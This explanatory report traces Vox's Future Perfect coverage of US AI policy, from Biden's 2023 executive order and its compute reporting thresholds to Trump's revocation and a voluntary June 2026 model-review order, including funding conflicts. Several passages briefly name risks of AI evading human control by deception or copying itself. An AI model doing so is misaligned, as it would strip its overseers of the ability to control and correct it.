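# How Vox's Future Perfect Has Covered US Federal AI Policy, from Biden's Executive Order to the Fight over State AI Laws

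## What is Future Perfect, and who pays for its reporting?

Future Perfect is a section of the American news site Vox that launched on 15 October 2018. Effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of doing the most good, influences how the section's editors choose and frame stories. Many effective altruists prioritize catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence (AI), and the section had published long explainers on those risks by 2019. Its writers and colleagues on other Vox desks later covered President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, AI hearings and bills in Congress, President Donald Trump's revocation of the order in January 2025, and the attempts since then to override state AI laws.

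Much of that story depends on the difference between an executive order and a statute. A statute is a law that Congress passes and the president signs, or that Congress enacts over a veto. It stays in force until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It has to rest on the Constitution or on existing statutes, and a later president can revoke it without Congress, as Trump did with Biden's order. When federal law overrides state law, this is called preemption. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a valid federal statute overrides any state rule that conflicts with it. Congress can also forbid the states to regulate a subject at all, which is roughly what the ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws proposed in 2025 would have done. A president cannot preempt state law merely by ordering it,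 but an order can direct agencies to use powers they already have, for instance by suing a state.

### Why Vox started it

The idea for Future Perfect came from Ezra Klein, one of Vox's founders, and Dylan Matthews, one of its first employees. Kelsey Piper, in *Future Perfect*, a talk to an effective altruism conference in October 2019, traced it to an argument the two men used to have when they covered Senate procedure for the Washington Post. Matthews would ask whether any of it was important, and Klein would reply that if they covered what was important, "we'd never write about anything but malaria." In 2018 a grant from the Rockefeller Foundation let them cover more of what they considered important. Matthews argued in Nieman Lab's *Will Vox’s new section on effective altruism…well, do any good?* (2018) that traditional news sections gave little attention to some subjects with large effects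 on human beings, and that newspapers treated animal welfare as a matter for animal rights people.

Piper, one of the first staff writers, said Future Perfect's editors assume that readers care about the most important questions in the world, just as sports editors assume that readers care about sport. They therefore choose stories on subjects such as cash transfers to the very poor, factory farms, pandemics and AI. Piper found many ideas by reading journals and the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Vox also wanted every article to make sense to a smart reader with no background in the subject.

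Piper stressed that the section was not a project of the movement, which was partly why Vox avoided a name like "Effective Altruism Vox". She said Future Perfect would send readers to the charity evaluator GiveWell only as long as GiveWell deserved it. If its staff turned out to be buying yachts with the money, she and her colleagues would report that in detail. Still, the movement's way of measuring success had some influence on her. She told the audience with evident pleasure that GiveWell's donors had credited Vox with about $250,000 of gifts in 2018, though the section existed for less than three months of that year. She added that Vox's editors put good journalism first and did not base their decisions on such figures.

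In the talk, Piper described a simple account of AI, in which technology companies will probably do something stupid and the government should regulate them before they do. In her more complicated account, any group that builds advanced AI, whether a company, a government or a nonprofit, will run into very hard technical problems, and the results may be bad even under rules that looked conservative when lawmakers wrote them. She worried that popular articles might persuade many people of the simple account when the complicated one was true, and use up public goodwill on the wrong remedy. So a writer can share the movement's fears about AI and still doubt that a given bill or order would help.

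Some more recent descriptions of the section do not name effective altruism. Vox's author page *Dylan Matthews*, as it stood in June 2025, said the section covers people and institutions trying to do the most good they can. Fix The News' *Solving the Narrative Deficit*, an interview from late 2025, introduced it as "an ambitious solutions journalism project".

### The writers, and the other desks

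Axios's *Ezra Klein and Lauren Williams are leaving Vox* (2020) reported Klein's departure in November 2020, so he took little part in what followed. Four other people were more important to the AI coverage, and at least three of them have also left.

Matthews was head writer from the launch, and his beat included global health, economic policy and philanthropy. In October 2025, Chris Roush reported in *Vox senior correspondent Matthews is departing* that Matthews was going to Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker with close ties to effective altruism. By August 2025, Piper had moved to The Argument, a new liberal magazine. Semafor's *The left gets a new publication* described her last position at Future Perfect as contributing editor. According to The Argument's *The Team*, she still reports on AI for the magazine.

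Sigal Samuel is a senior reporter who writes mainly about consciousness, AI and neuroscience and the ethical problems they raise, according to Interfaith America's profile, *Sigal Samuel*. In March 2026 Vox was still running her work on its front page under the Future Perfect label. Bryan Walsh, a former Time correspondent and the author of a book on existential risks, ran the section as an editorial director. He left in August 2026 for Coefficient Giving, according to Roush (2026), *Walsh departs Vox for Coefficient Giving*. The same grantmaker had hired Matthews ten months earlier, when it was still called Open Philanthropy.

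Much of Vox's AI policy coverage came from outside Future Perfect. *Overwhelmed by headlines these days*, a newsletter to Vox readers, described Walsh as overseeing four teams: Future Perfect, tech, climate and world. The tech desk was therefore separate from Future Perfect, though Walsh oversaw both. The daily podcast "Today, Explained", which also covered AI policy, belonged to another team. A byline doesn't reliably show which desk an article came from. In the spring of 2025, Matthews published "The right refuses to take AI seriously" under the Future Perfect label and an attack on the Republican budget bill under the Policy label. The label is a better guide, and it matters here because most of the grants discussed below went to Future Perfect alone.

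### The donors

Rockefeller funded the section's launch with $380,000 over 14 months, a spokesperson told Nieman Lab. The money paid for new writers, an editor and a social media manager, and let Matthews leave the politics beat. It also freed the section from the traffic targets that many Vox departments had to meet. Rockefeller, which Piper described as not particularly oriented towards effective altruism, did not renew the grant.

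The EA Forum's entry on Future Perfect lists the next major donors as James McClave in 2020, Animal Charity Evaluators (which rates animal charities) in 2020 and 2021, and the BEMC Foundation from 2021 to 2023. McClave, who works at the Manhattan trading firm Jane Street, and his wife, Emily Berger, are the officers of the BEMC Foundation. *One of the top donors to a pro-Biden dark-money group*, a March 2024 CNN report by Casey Tolan, put the foundation's total gifts to Future Perfect at about $2.5 million. If the foundation gave all of that in the three years the Forum lists, it gave more than $800,000 a year, about two and a half times Rockefeller's rate.

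McClave was also an early investor in Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Tolan reported that he took part in its first two large funding rounds, in 2021 and 2022. Anthropic (2021) announced that the first raised $124 million. The company also named Jim McClave among the investors in the second, which was led by Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder who later went to prison for fraud. On the Forum's list, the BEMC Foundation was still a major donor in 2023, the year of Biden's order, so an investor in an AI developer was helping to pay for reporting on how Washington should treat AI developers.

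Funding after 2023 is much less clear. In June 2025 Vox still credited "grants from foundations and individual donors" on Matthews's page, without naming them. LittleSis, a database of ties among powerful people, lists Bankman-Fried's Building a Stronger Future Foundation as a Vox donor but gives no amount or date, so the listing is a lead at best. At least one grant for AI reporting at Vox was not labeled as Future Perfect funding. In August 2025 Outrider (2025), a foundation concerned with nuclear threats and climate change, announced a fellowship on AI and nuclear weapons for the Vox journalist Joshua Keating.

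### The OpenAI agreement and the new owner

Vox's parent has a contract with a different AI company, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Vox Media, which then owned Vox, The Verge and New York Magazine among others, announced the partnership on 29 May 2024. The multi-year deal lets OpenAI train its models on the publisher's archive, according to Axios' *The Atlantic, Vox Media ink licensing, product deals with OpenAI* (2024). Under the terms described in OpenAI's *A Content and Product Partnership with Vox Media* (2024), ChatGPT can also use Vox Media's journalism in its answers, crediting the brand and linking back to it, and the two companies agreed to develop products for Vox Media's audience and advertisers. The price is secret, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Strikes Licensing Deals With The Atlantic and Vox Media* (2024) noted.

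Aftermath, a site owned by its journalists, drew the harshest conclusion, that readers could no longer trust these newsrooms on AI at all, however good the individual reporters were. That seems too strong, but the deal does make it harder to say who might be buying influence over the coverage. OpenAI and Anthropic are rivals, so if both ties biased Vox's coverage, there is no particular reason to expect them to bias it in the same direction.

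Vox Media has since been split up. Penske Media bought The Verge and several other brands (Knapp, 2026, *Penske Acquires Remaining Vox Media Brands One Month After Murdoch*). In July 2026, James Murdoch's holding company, Lupa Systems, completed its purchase of Vox, New York Magazine and the podcast network. Six weeks later, Vox laid off four people. *Vox.com Lays Off 4 Employees After Murdoch Acquisition* (Katz, 2026) cites a source who said the sale was not the reason. Vox's editor-in-chief, Swati Sharma, told staff that coverage would narrow to five areas: changes in society, shifting power, everyday economics, wellbeing and the natural world. AI policy is not one of the five, but it could fit under at least two of them.

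### The objection to donor-funded AI journalism

People who want the government to regulate AI and people who own part of an AI company both have an interest in what voters and legislators believe about it. A donor from either group who pays reporters' salaries can increase coverage of a danger the donor cares about without telling reporters what to write, and readers will take the result for ordinary news judgement. Such influence would be worth having, since Piper said in her talk that senators often shared the section's articles and that Barack Obama had recommended some of them.

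The most detailed version of this complaint is about other newsrooms. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* examined the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places fellows at outlets such as Bloomberg, the Guardian and NBC News and pays their salaries. Tarbell's largest donor is Open Philanthropy. Its fellowship grew from seven people in 2024 to 16 in 2025, and the Examiner found that AI safety and regulation were among the subjects the 2025 group covered most. This is weak evidence of slant, because the Examiner did not compare the fellows with AI reporters on ordinary salaries, who also write about regulation and deepfakes. Some of the subjects it counted, such as data centres' electricity use, are also hardly specific to effective altruism. Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, replied that fellows and host newsrooms have complete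 autonomy and that donors get no say in the work.

The closest link to Future Perfect in the Examiner's findings is that Tarbell's hosts included The Verge, then a sister site of Vox with its own newsroom. Critics have also targeted Piper's new employer, The Argument. The Examiner reported that Open Philanthropy gave it $1 million in June 2025, and The Nation (2025) objected to its investors, including the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy. None of this is evidence about how Vox edited Piper's earlier articles.

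Vox's own potential conflicts of interest are the grants, McClave's stake in Anthropic, and the later careers of Matthews and Walsh. No donor is known to have asked for a story or killed one. In 2019 Piper said that the section would probably refuse money from Open Philanthropy, because readers, "and possibly us", might then doubt that its writers could speak freely. Six years later the head writer went to work there, and the editor followed. Their moves suggest that the distance Piper wanted to keep was never very great, but they don't prove that their earlier work was biased.

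One answer to the objection is that the founders already held these views. Piper described herself, Matthews and Klein as effective altruists. She also thought that without grants Vox would have kept the writers but moved them to subjects that drew more readers, with more coverage of AI and plant-based meat and less of global health. If she was right, the early grants paid for articles about poverty, and the AI articles would have been commercially viable without them. But she was a staff writer guessing in front of a friendly audience, before the BEMC Foundation became a major donor.

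In the July 2026 version of its ethics policy, Vox (2026) states that grants do not affect its editorial independence. It promises a disclosure when it writes about a company with which it has a "current grant funding or investment relationship", and says it will disclose other conflicts "when editorially appropriate". Future Perfect says in its own statement that its writers may have given money to organisations they cover, and promises to tell readers when this is relevant.

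The firm promise covers less than it appears to. The donor is one of Anthropic's investors, not Anthropic itself. OpenAI's contract is a licence and product deal, which is not a grant and does not appear to be an investment. Editors can print a notice in both cases, and have good reason to, but the wording leaves the decision to them. The word "current" also means the duty can lapse once a grant ends, even though a donor's shares may keep their value for years.

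A disclosure notice helps readers judge the article it appears on. A reader who knows that a backer of the section put money into Anthropic can read praise of Anthropic's preferred rules with more care. Readers can also compare an article about an executive order with the text of the order, whoever paid for the article. Disclosure helps much less with the choice of subject, because it can't show which articles an editor would have commissioned instead with other donors or none.

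## How did Vox explain Biden's AI order and the plans in Congress?

In August 2023, three months before Biden signed his order, Dylan Matthews published "The AI rules that US policymakers are considering, explained" on Vox. It was probably a Future Perfect article, since Matthews was the section's head writer. However, a blog repost of the text, *US, Other Nations Considering Regulating AI Like Atomic Energy, Weapons* (Low, 2023), credits it to Re/code, Vox's former technology site.

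Matthews thought Washington had many principles for AI and few plans. Officials called for American leadership or for further study, and he wanted to know what they might actually do. He sorted the ideas in circulation into rules, institutions, money and people. These were among the main ones:

| Proposal | What it would do | Main backers |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Let citizens sue AI companies, and prosecutors indict them, over certain harms | Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) |
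| Bias checks | Make companies evaluate their systems for bias, with the Federal Trade Commission as enforcer | Senator Ron Wyden (Democrat) |
| Biological risk | Have the health department assess whether AI could help people make bioweapons | Senators Ted Budd (Republican) and Ed Markey (Democrat) |
| Licensing | Require government approval for powerful models | Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jason Matheny of the Rand Corporation, Gary Marcus of New York University |
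| New regulator | Create an agency dedicated to AI, or to AI and social media | Altman, Marcus, Brad Smith of Microsoft, Senators Michael Bennet and Peter Welch (Democrats) |
| Public computing | Give universities and government researchers computing power and data | A federal task force, which asked for $2.6 billion over six years |
| International agency | Oversee the most advanced AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency oversees nuclear power | OpenAI's leaders, UN Secretary-General António Guterres |

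According to Matthews, copyright and privacy had no such champions because agencies and courts were already dealing with them. The US Copyright Office had ruled that most AI output could not be copyrighted, copyright owners were suing over training data, and Italy had briefly banned ChatGPT on privacy grounds. Matthews grouped these subjects with algorithmic bias under AI ethics. He treated AI safety separately, defining it as the risk that AI systems escape human control or help terrorists and hostile states build weapons.

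He explained the safety proposals in more detail. Under one, by 24 governance experts, a company would have to assess a model's dangerous capabilities and how far people could control it before releasing it. Outsiders would audit the assessment, and regulators could shame a careless company or, in extreme cases, fine it. Licensing would go further by requiring a developer to get permission to release a model. The lawyer Andrew Tutt had proposed such a system in 2017, based on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). For example, a self-driving car's software might have to be as safe per mile as an ordinary car from 2012.

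The most technical idea came from Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist at Harvard. Code built into AI chips would save snapshots of a model during training. Inspectors could later compare the snapshots with the company's records to check whether the company had trained the model it said it had. Regulators would also watch chip orders so that nobody could secretly collect enough chips to avoid the system.

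Matthews also reported that the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, were wary of mandatory rules, which they feared might slow progress or protect the few companies that already led the field. Google's policy chief, Kent Walker, preferred to leave AI to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which, Matthews pointed out, can't compel companies to do anything. But Matthews did not return to the worry about protecting incumbents when he reported Altman's support for licences. It mattered most there, because OpenAI could afford to comply with a licensing system much more easily than a new competitor could.

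The explainer shows some influence from effective altruism. Matthews stated in his own voice that a sufficiently capable AI that humans could not shut down would pose a high risk of harming people. He did not say which proposal he favoured. He also wrote that Anthropic "has made safety a priority" and reported its proposal to give NIST another $15 million a year for AI work. An Anthropic investor was helping to fund Future Perfect that year. Low's repost of the explainer does not disclose this, though such a note can easily be lost in reposting.

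### From promises to an order

When Matthews was writing, the most concrete federal action on AI safety was a set of voluntary promises from AI companies, which Vox had reported in July. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI told the White House that they would test new models before release, partly with outside experts. They also promised to protect their model weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. In the White House's *Remarks by President Biden and Vice President Harris* (2023), Kamala Harris said the administration's talks with the companies aimed for a minimum baseline of responsible practice. The companies largely decided for themselves what counted as keeping their promises.

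Biden's order of 30 October went further. The next day, Vox published Sara Morrison's explainer, "President Biden's new plan to regulate AI", under technology, not Future Perfect. Morrison wrote that the administration would use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defence, to make developers of the most powerful models report to the government.

The order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), supports her. Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defines these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that are very good at dangerous tasks, or could easily be modified to be. Its examples are helping non-experts make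 biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control by deception. Effective altruists had worried about that last ability for years. Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a system fail or do harm.

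Morrison correctly wrote that the Commerce Department would set the technical thresholds for these reports, but Biden also set interim ones. A model fell under the rule if its training took more than 10²⁶ simple arithmetical operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). For a model trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Owners also had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second.

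Suppose a company trains a model on a cluster of exactly that size and runs it at half its theoretical speed. In 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, the cluster performs 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, which puts the model above the threshold. If the company stops after 20 days, the total is about 8.6 × 10²⁵ and the model is below the threshold, although the cluster's owner must still report the cluster. A model trained mainly on biological data would pass the lower threshold after 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes, on the same cluster.

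The general threshold was very high for 2023. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released nine months after the order, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations by the company's count, well under half the limit. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule that kept the 10²⁶ figure, but it had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order.

### The other provisions

Morrison also covered the standards that NIST was to write for red-team testing. Some coverage made the order's testing rules sound stricter than they were. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* said red-team testing would be mandatory for models larger than GPT-4, but Section 4.2 only required companies to hand over test results. Until NIST published its guidance, they had to include the results of any testing they had done on subjects such as biological weapons, software vulnerabilities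 and a model's ability to copy itself. A company that had done no testing could arguably have complied by saying so.

Biden mostly commissioned studies and tools to address biological and nuclear risks. The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to make biological or nuclear weapons, and its report to the president had to recommend how to regulate the models. The Department of Energy had 270 days to produce a plan for tools that would test whether a model's answers posed nuclear, biological or chemical threats.

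The order's provision on gene-synthesis screening was stronger. Some companies make DNA to order, and the fear is that a customer could use AI to design a dangerous sequence and then buy it. Biden told the White House science office to write a framework that would "encourage" these companies to screen orders and customers. Federal agencies that fund life-science research then had to require their grantees to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework. A supplier that ignored it would lose those customers but could still sell to privately funded buyers.

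The sections on privacy and deepfakes, which Morrison also described, required much less of private companies. Section 9 covered the personal data that agencies buy, including from data brokers, and research into techniques that protect privacy. In the fact sheet that Keegan (2023) annotated in *The Problems Biden's AI Order Must Address*, the White House also called on Congress to pass a data privacy law, but Section 9 contains no such request.

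To address deepfakes, the order gave the Commerce Department 240 days to report on how to label and detect synthetic content, and 180 more to write guidance. The White House budget office then had another 180 days to tell agencies how to label their own material. The order did not require anyone outside the government to label anything. If officials had used all 600 days, agencies would have received their instructions in June 2025, five months after the order ended.

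Biden adopted milder forms of several ideas on Matthews's list. The cluster reports were a weak version of Shavit's monitoring. *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024) also lists easier visas for AI specialists and a pilot programme to share research computing. The order left out licensing and an independent AI regulator, the two ideas Altman had endorsed before the Senate.

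### Did the order have the force of law?

Morrison's main judgement on the order was that many of its provisions lacked the force of law. She was right to say "many" rather than "all". Most of the order had no direct effect on companies, but Section 4.2 rested on a statute and used the word "require", and in January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had begun compelling developers to report.

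Several critics missed that distinction. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) called the order "soft law" that largely replaced enforceable regulation with voluntary commitments. Axios' *What's in Biden's AI executive order — and what's not* (2023) called the approach "more carrot than stick" and said it depended largely on the goodwill of technology companies. Both descriptions fit the guidance on watermarks but not the reports on large models, which companies had to give the government.

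Others who wanted stronger rules were concerned with what would happen next. Sarah Myers West, quoted in AI Now Institute's *Biden signs executive order to oversee and invest in AI*, praised the attention to labour and civil rights but said everything would depend on strong enforcement. Brian Chen of the research group Data & Society told Axios that enthusiasm for red-teaming had pushed aside other checks, such as formal assessments of an algorithm's effects on the public. His point is a good one, because a red team can find that a chatbot will explain how to culture a pathogen but is much less likely to find that a hiring system has been rejecting qualified people for years.

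Free-market critics objected to the same provisions for the opposite reason. Reason (2023) collected several of their complaints, including the investor Paul Graham's warning that the government was heading towards regulating private individuals' computing "at an exponential rate". In 2023 this was a long way off, since a cluster of the reportable size would have needed about 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips. But Graham was warning about the trend, and a fixed threshold does cover smaller and smaller users as chips improve. The order partly addressed this concern by requiring the Commerce Department to update the thresholds regularly, but it did not require officials to raise them.

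Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute feared that voluntary guidelines would turn into a "back-door regulatory regime for AI", according to the institute's *Biden touts safety in AI order that gives feds more control*. The order's text gives him some support. Section 4.3 told officials to put NIST's voluntary AI framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, such as power grids, and then to take steps to make all or part of those guidelines mandatory. Biden was openly using guidance as a first stage of regulation. Whether that was a back door depends on one's view of the agencies, which would still have needed legal authority from Congress for each rule.

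So Morrison's reading holds up better than the more dramatic ones on either side, and it was close to the common view among reporters. Platformer's *Biden seeks to rein in AI* also noted that the order had less force than legislation. Stanford Law School's *The politics of Biden's vast new AI order* reported a more practical doubt from Daniel Ho, who pointed out that the federal government had struggled to carry out earlier orders on AI.

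### The hard part

Morrison also thought the hard part would be Congress. She reported that Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, praised the order and said Congress now had to legislate. Matthews had been more hopeful in August, when he expected more specific action soon and wrote that AI was not an area of "intractable gridlock in DC, at least not yet".

He had reasons for this. On 16 May 2023 Altman, Marcus and Christina Montgomery of IBM testified before a Senate subcommittee led by Blumenthal and Hawley. Altman, who headed the largest AI start-up, asked the senators to regulate his industry. In July the same subcommittee heard from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Matthews wrote that in January he would have been shocked to hear that Congress would take such people's ideas seriously. Both parties were interested, as Covington's *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Policy*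 (2023) also noted in October.

Bills followed quickly. Lenhart (2023) found in *Federal Legislative Proposals Pertaining to Generative AI* that the hearings had revived the idea of an agency that could license AI, a sort of "FDA for AI". AI Now Institute's *Comparison of FDA Mechanisms and AI Regulatory Proposals* includes a bill by Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a Republican, to create a digital consumer protection commission. Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework in September under which an independent body would license the most advanced models. By the end of that Congress, in January 2025, members had introduced at least 150 AI-related bills.

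In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, had promised prompt legislation, but he chose to educate senators before drafting any. Between September and December he held nine "AI Insight Forums", closed to the press and the public. Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg attended the first, and later meetings covered subjects such as elections, copyright and catastrophic risk. Hawley skipped the first and objected that the Senate was taking private advice from the companies it was supposed to regulate. The forums took up most of the autumn, and a presidential election year followed.

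Schumer and three colleagues, two of them Republicans, published their conclusions in May 2024. They left most regulatory questions to the Senate's committees and did not recommend a licensing system or a new regulator. They also wanted at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence. *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)*, a close reading of the document, noted that the senators wanted this money to come from emergency appropriations. The reviewer made fun of Washington's use of the word "emergency", but conceded that events in AI would move much faster than Congress's ordinary procedures.

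Very little of this became law. The annual defence acts included some AI provisions, and the one Biden signed in December 2024 stated that AI should not compromise the principle of human control over the use of nuclear weapons. This policy statement was weaker than the bipartisan proposal Matthews had reported on, which would have banned AI from making launch decisions. A Senate committee approved a bill to give the government's new AI Safety Institute a basis in statute, but the full Senate never voted on it. A 2024 bill against publishing intimate images without consent, including deepfakes, passed only in the next Congress.

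CSIS's *The Biden Administration's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* had made the same point as Morrison, that Biden was relying on executive power because Congress could not agree. Neither chamber passed a bill to write the reporting rules for large models into law, so Trump could end them by rescinding the order on his first day back in office. NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, which used to be the agency's page on its duties under the order, now contains only a one-sentence notice that the order was rescinded.

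## What did Future Perfect's writers make of Trump's reversal?

Trump undid the 2023 order in two steps. On 20 January 2025, hours after taking office, he signed an order that cancelled nearly 80 of Biden's executive actions. The AI order was item (ggg), the 59th on the list, according to Counsel Stack, a legal database. Trump did not replace it that day. On 23 January he signed a second order, which told officials to find and undo what agencies had done on Biden's instructions.

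### What ended and what survived

The revocation immediately ended the requirement that developers of the most advanced models share their safety test results with the government, as Axios (2025) reported the next day. The Commerce Department had not finished its permanent rule, so Trump had no separate regulation to repeal.

Agencies had already done most of the other work. *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025), an alert from the law firm Wiley, noted that by the Biden administration's account, agencies had met every goal except a few due in 2025. Trump could cancel the instruction to write a report, but the report and any policy an agency had adopted because of it still existed.

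In the second order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump told three White House advisers to review everything agencies had already done under the 2023 order and identify whatever might obstruct a new policy of sustaining and enhancing America's "global AI dominance". Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those measures as far as the law allowed, and grant exemptions in the meantime. Trump named only two measures, both White House budget office memoranda, one on how agencies use AI and one on how they buy it. The budget office had 60 days to revise them, and the advisers had 180 days to write an action plan.

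Eric Gastfriend of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI safeguards, called the second order a "placeholder" in an Associated Press report by O'Brien and Parvini (2025), *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies*. He also said agencies had frozen their AI policy work as soon as Trump revoked Biden's order, before any review had begun.

Still, much of Biden's policy survived. The budget office replaced both memoranda in April 2025 but kept each agency's chief AI officer and minimum safeguards for the riskiest federal uses. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* pointed out that the January order did not settle the future of the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in 2024 to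 let the institute test their models, and Google, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements in May 2026, according to TechYes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026).

Trump also kept Biden's January 2025 order on building data centres until July. *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order* (Frazier, 2025) suggested that he may have spared it because he wanted the industry to grow. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) wrote that the administration had spent its first year dismantling "every meaningful AI safety effort" of Biden's. That exaggerates, since the testing body and its agreements remained, but Trump did end the only part that companies were legally required to follow.

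### Was the 2023 order a burden?

Fortune (2024) reported that the 2024 Republican platform had called the order "dangerous" and said it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. In January the White House said Biden had hampered private companies by "imposing government control over AI development and deployment", a line that the Lexington Institute's *Trump Cleans Up AI Policy to Beat China* quoted with approval. Daniel Cochrane of the conservative Heritage Foundation made the same case in the Washington Examiner's *Trump reestablishes AI Wild West with executive order* (2025), calling the order an attempt to "tightly monitor and control" how companies designed new models.

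"Monitor" is fair because Biden made companies report on their largest models, but "control" is wrong because he gave no official the power to block a release or demand changes. The Lexington Institute also repeated the common mistake that developers had to run safety tests. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, more accurately described the duties as "basic safety reporting requirements". The critics had a stronger case about the future, because a company planning years ahead could reasonably worry that more of Biden's guidance would become binding.

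A week after the revocation, technology shares fell sharply following the release of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that came close to the best American ones. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, claimed that this proved Trump right, because Biden's rules had held back American companies while China imposed nothing similar. But Fortune (2025) pointed out that China had recently adopted extensive safety rules for AI companies.

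Another problem with Sacks's argument is that the reporting duty would not have applied to an American start-up that built a model like R1. DeepSeek reported that it trained the underlying model, V3, on 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of text), using 37 billion parameters for each one. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token puts the total at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of Biden's threshold. The extra training that turned V3 into R1 would not have closed that gap.

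The administration's case therefore depends less on how burdensome the 2023 order was than on how close the race with China is. If the two countries are nearly level and the winner gains a lasting advantage, even a small delay could matter. Vice President JD Vance took roughly this view in Paris in February 2025, when he said "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He also suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might want to crush their competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Matthews had reported a similar worry in his 2023 explainer. The July 2025 action plan was titled "Winning the Race". Arbel and Tokson, by contrast, argue that the contest with China is not really a race and is not worth running as one.

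### Piper and Matthews

It is unclear whether Future Perfect published an article on the revocation itself. The evidence of its writers' views is indirect and concerns the administration's general attitude more than either January order.

Kelsey Piper discussed the change at length outside Vox, in an interview of more than 75 minutes with the libertarian magazine Reason. Reason recorded the interview, *Kelsey Piper*, on 13 February 2025, two days after Vance's speech, and released it in March. The hosts began by asking her to compare Vance's speech with Kamala Harris's call for guardrails in London in November 2023. They spent about 16 minutes on China and DeepSeek and nine on government oversight and protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. One chapter is titled "The reckless pace of AI development". Reason chose the chapter headings, so they are better evidence of the hosts' questions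 than of Piper's answers.

Reason's interest in Piper is notable because in 2023 the magazine had collected complaints that Biden's order went too far. It introduced her as knowledgeable and reasonable, which fits the doubts about regulation in her 2019 talk. She still may not have welcomed the revocation. Someone who thinks nobody yet knows the right rules has a good reason to want the government to keep collecting information, and the reporting duty mostly did that. This is an inference from her earlier views, and she may have judged the order differently.

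Reason also recommended two of Piper's Vox articles, "Four different ways of understanding AI—and its risks" and "It's getting harder to measure just how good AI is getting". If Piper was right in the second article, Trump stopped the government from getting test results under the 2023 order just as outsiders were finding it harder to judge the models for themselves.

Dylan Matthews's headline was blunter. "The right refuses to take AI seriously" appeared under the Future Perfect label in the spring of 2025. Editors often write headlines, so this one may reflect the section's view as much as his, but it is far less optimistic than his 2023 explainer. Most defenders of the 2023 order objected to the loss of particular safeguards, whereas the headline's complaint was that conservatives were misjudging the technology itself. That objection was more natural for a section whose writers had been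 warning about advanced AI since 2018, long before the order.

Both writers had left by the time the administration began to change its mind. How Vox covered that change in 2026 is also unclear.

### The order of June 2026

Trump's reversal followed the April 2026 release of Mythos, an Anthropic model that was alarmingly good at finding weaknesses in software. Officials who had scoffed at AI safety a year earlier began to reconsider. O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that Trump planned to sign an order on the subject in May, postponed the ceremony, and signed a revised version less than two weeks later, on 2 June.

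The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out how the review should work. Agencies had 60 days to design it. They first had to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and related tasks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses these tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. This is meant to let the people who run hospitals, banks and power grids repair their systems before criminals get the same model.

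Companies can decline to take part. Trump also added a clause stating that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Some of his officials had publicly compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", the phrase from the 2023 Senate hearings. But Tech Policy Press found that both the May draft and the final text ruled this out.

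| | The 2023 order | The June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as an interim threshold | Those the NSA selects using classified tests |
| Main dangers | Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control | Cyberattacks |
| What the government receives | Reports on training, security and test results | Access to the model for up to 30 days |
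| Licence to release a model | Not required | Not required |

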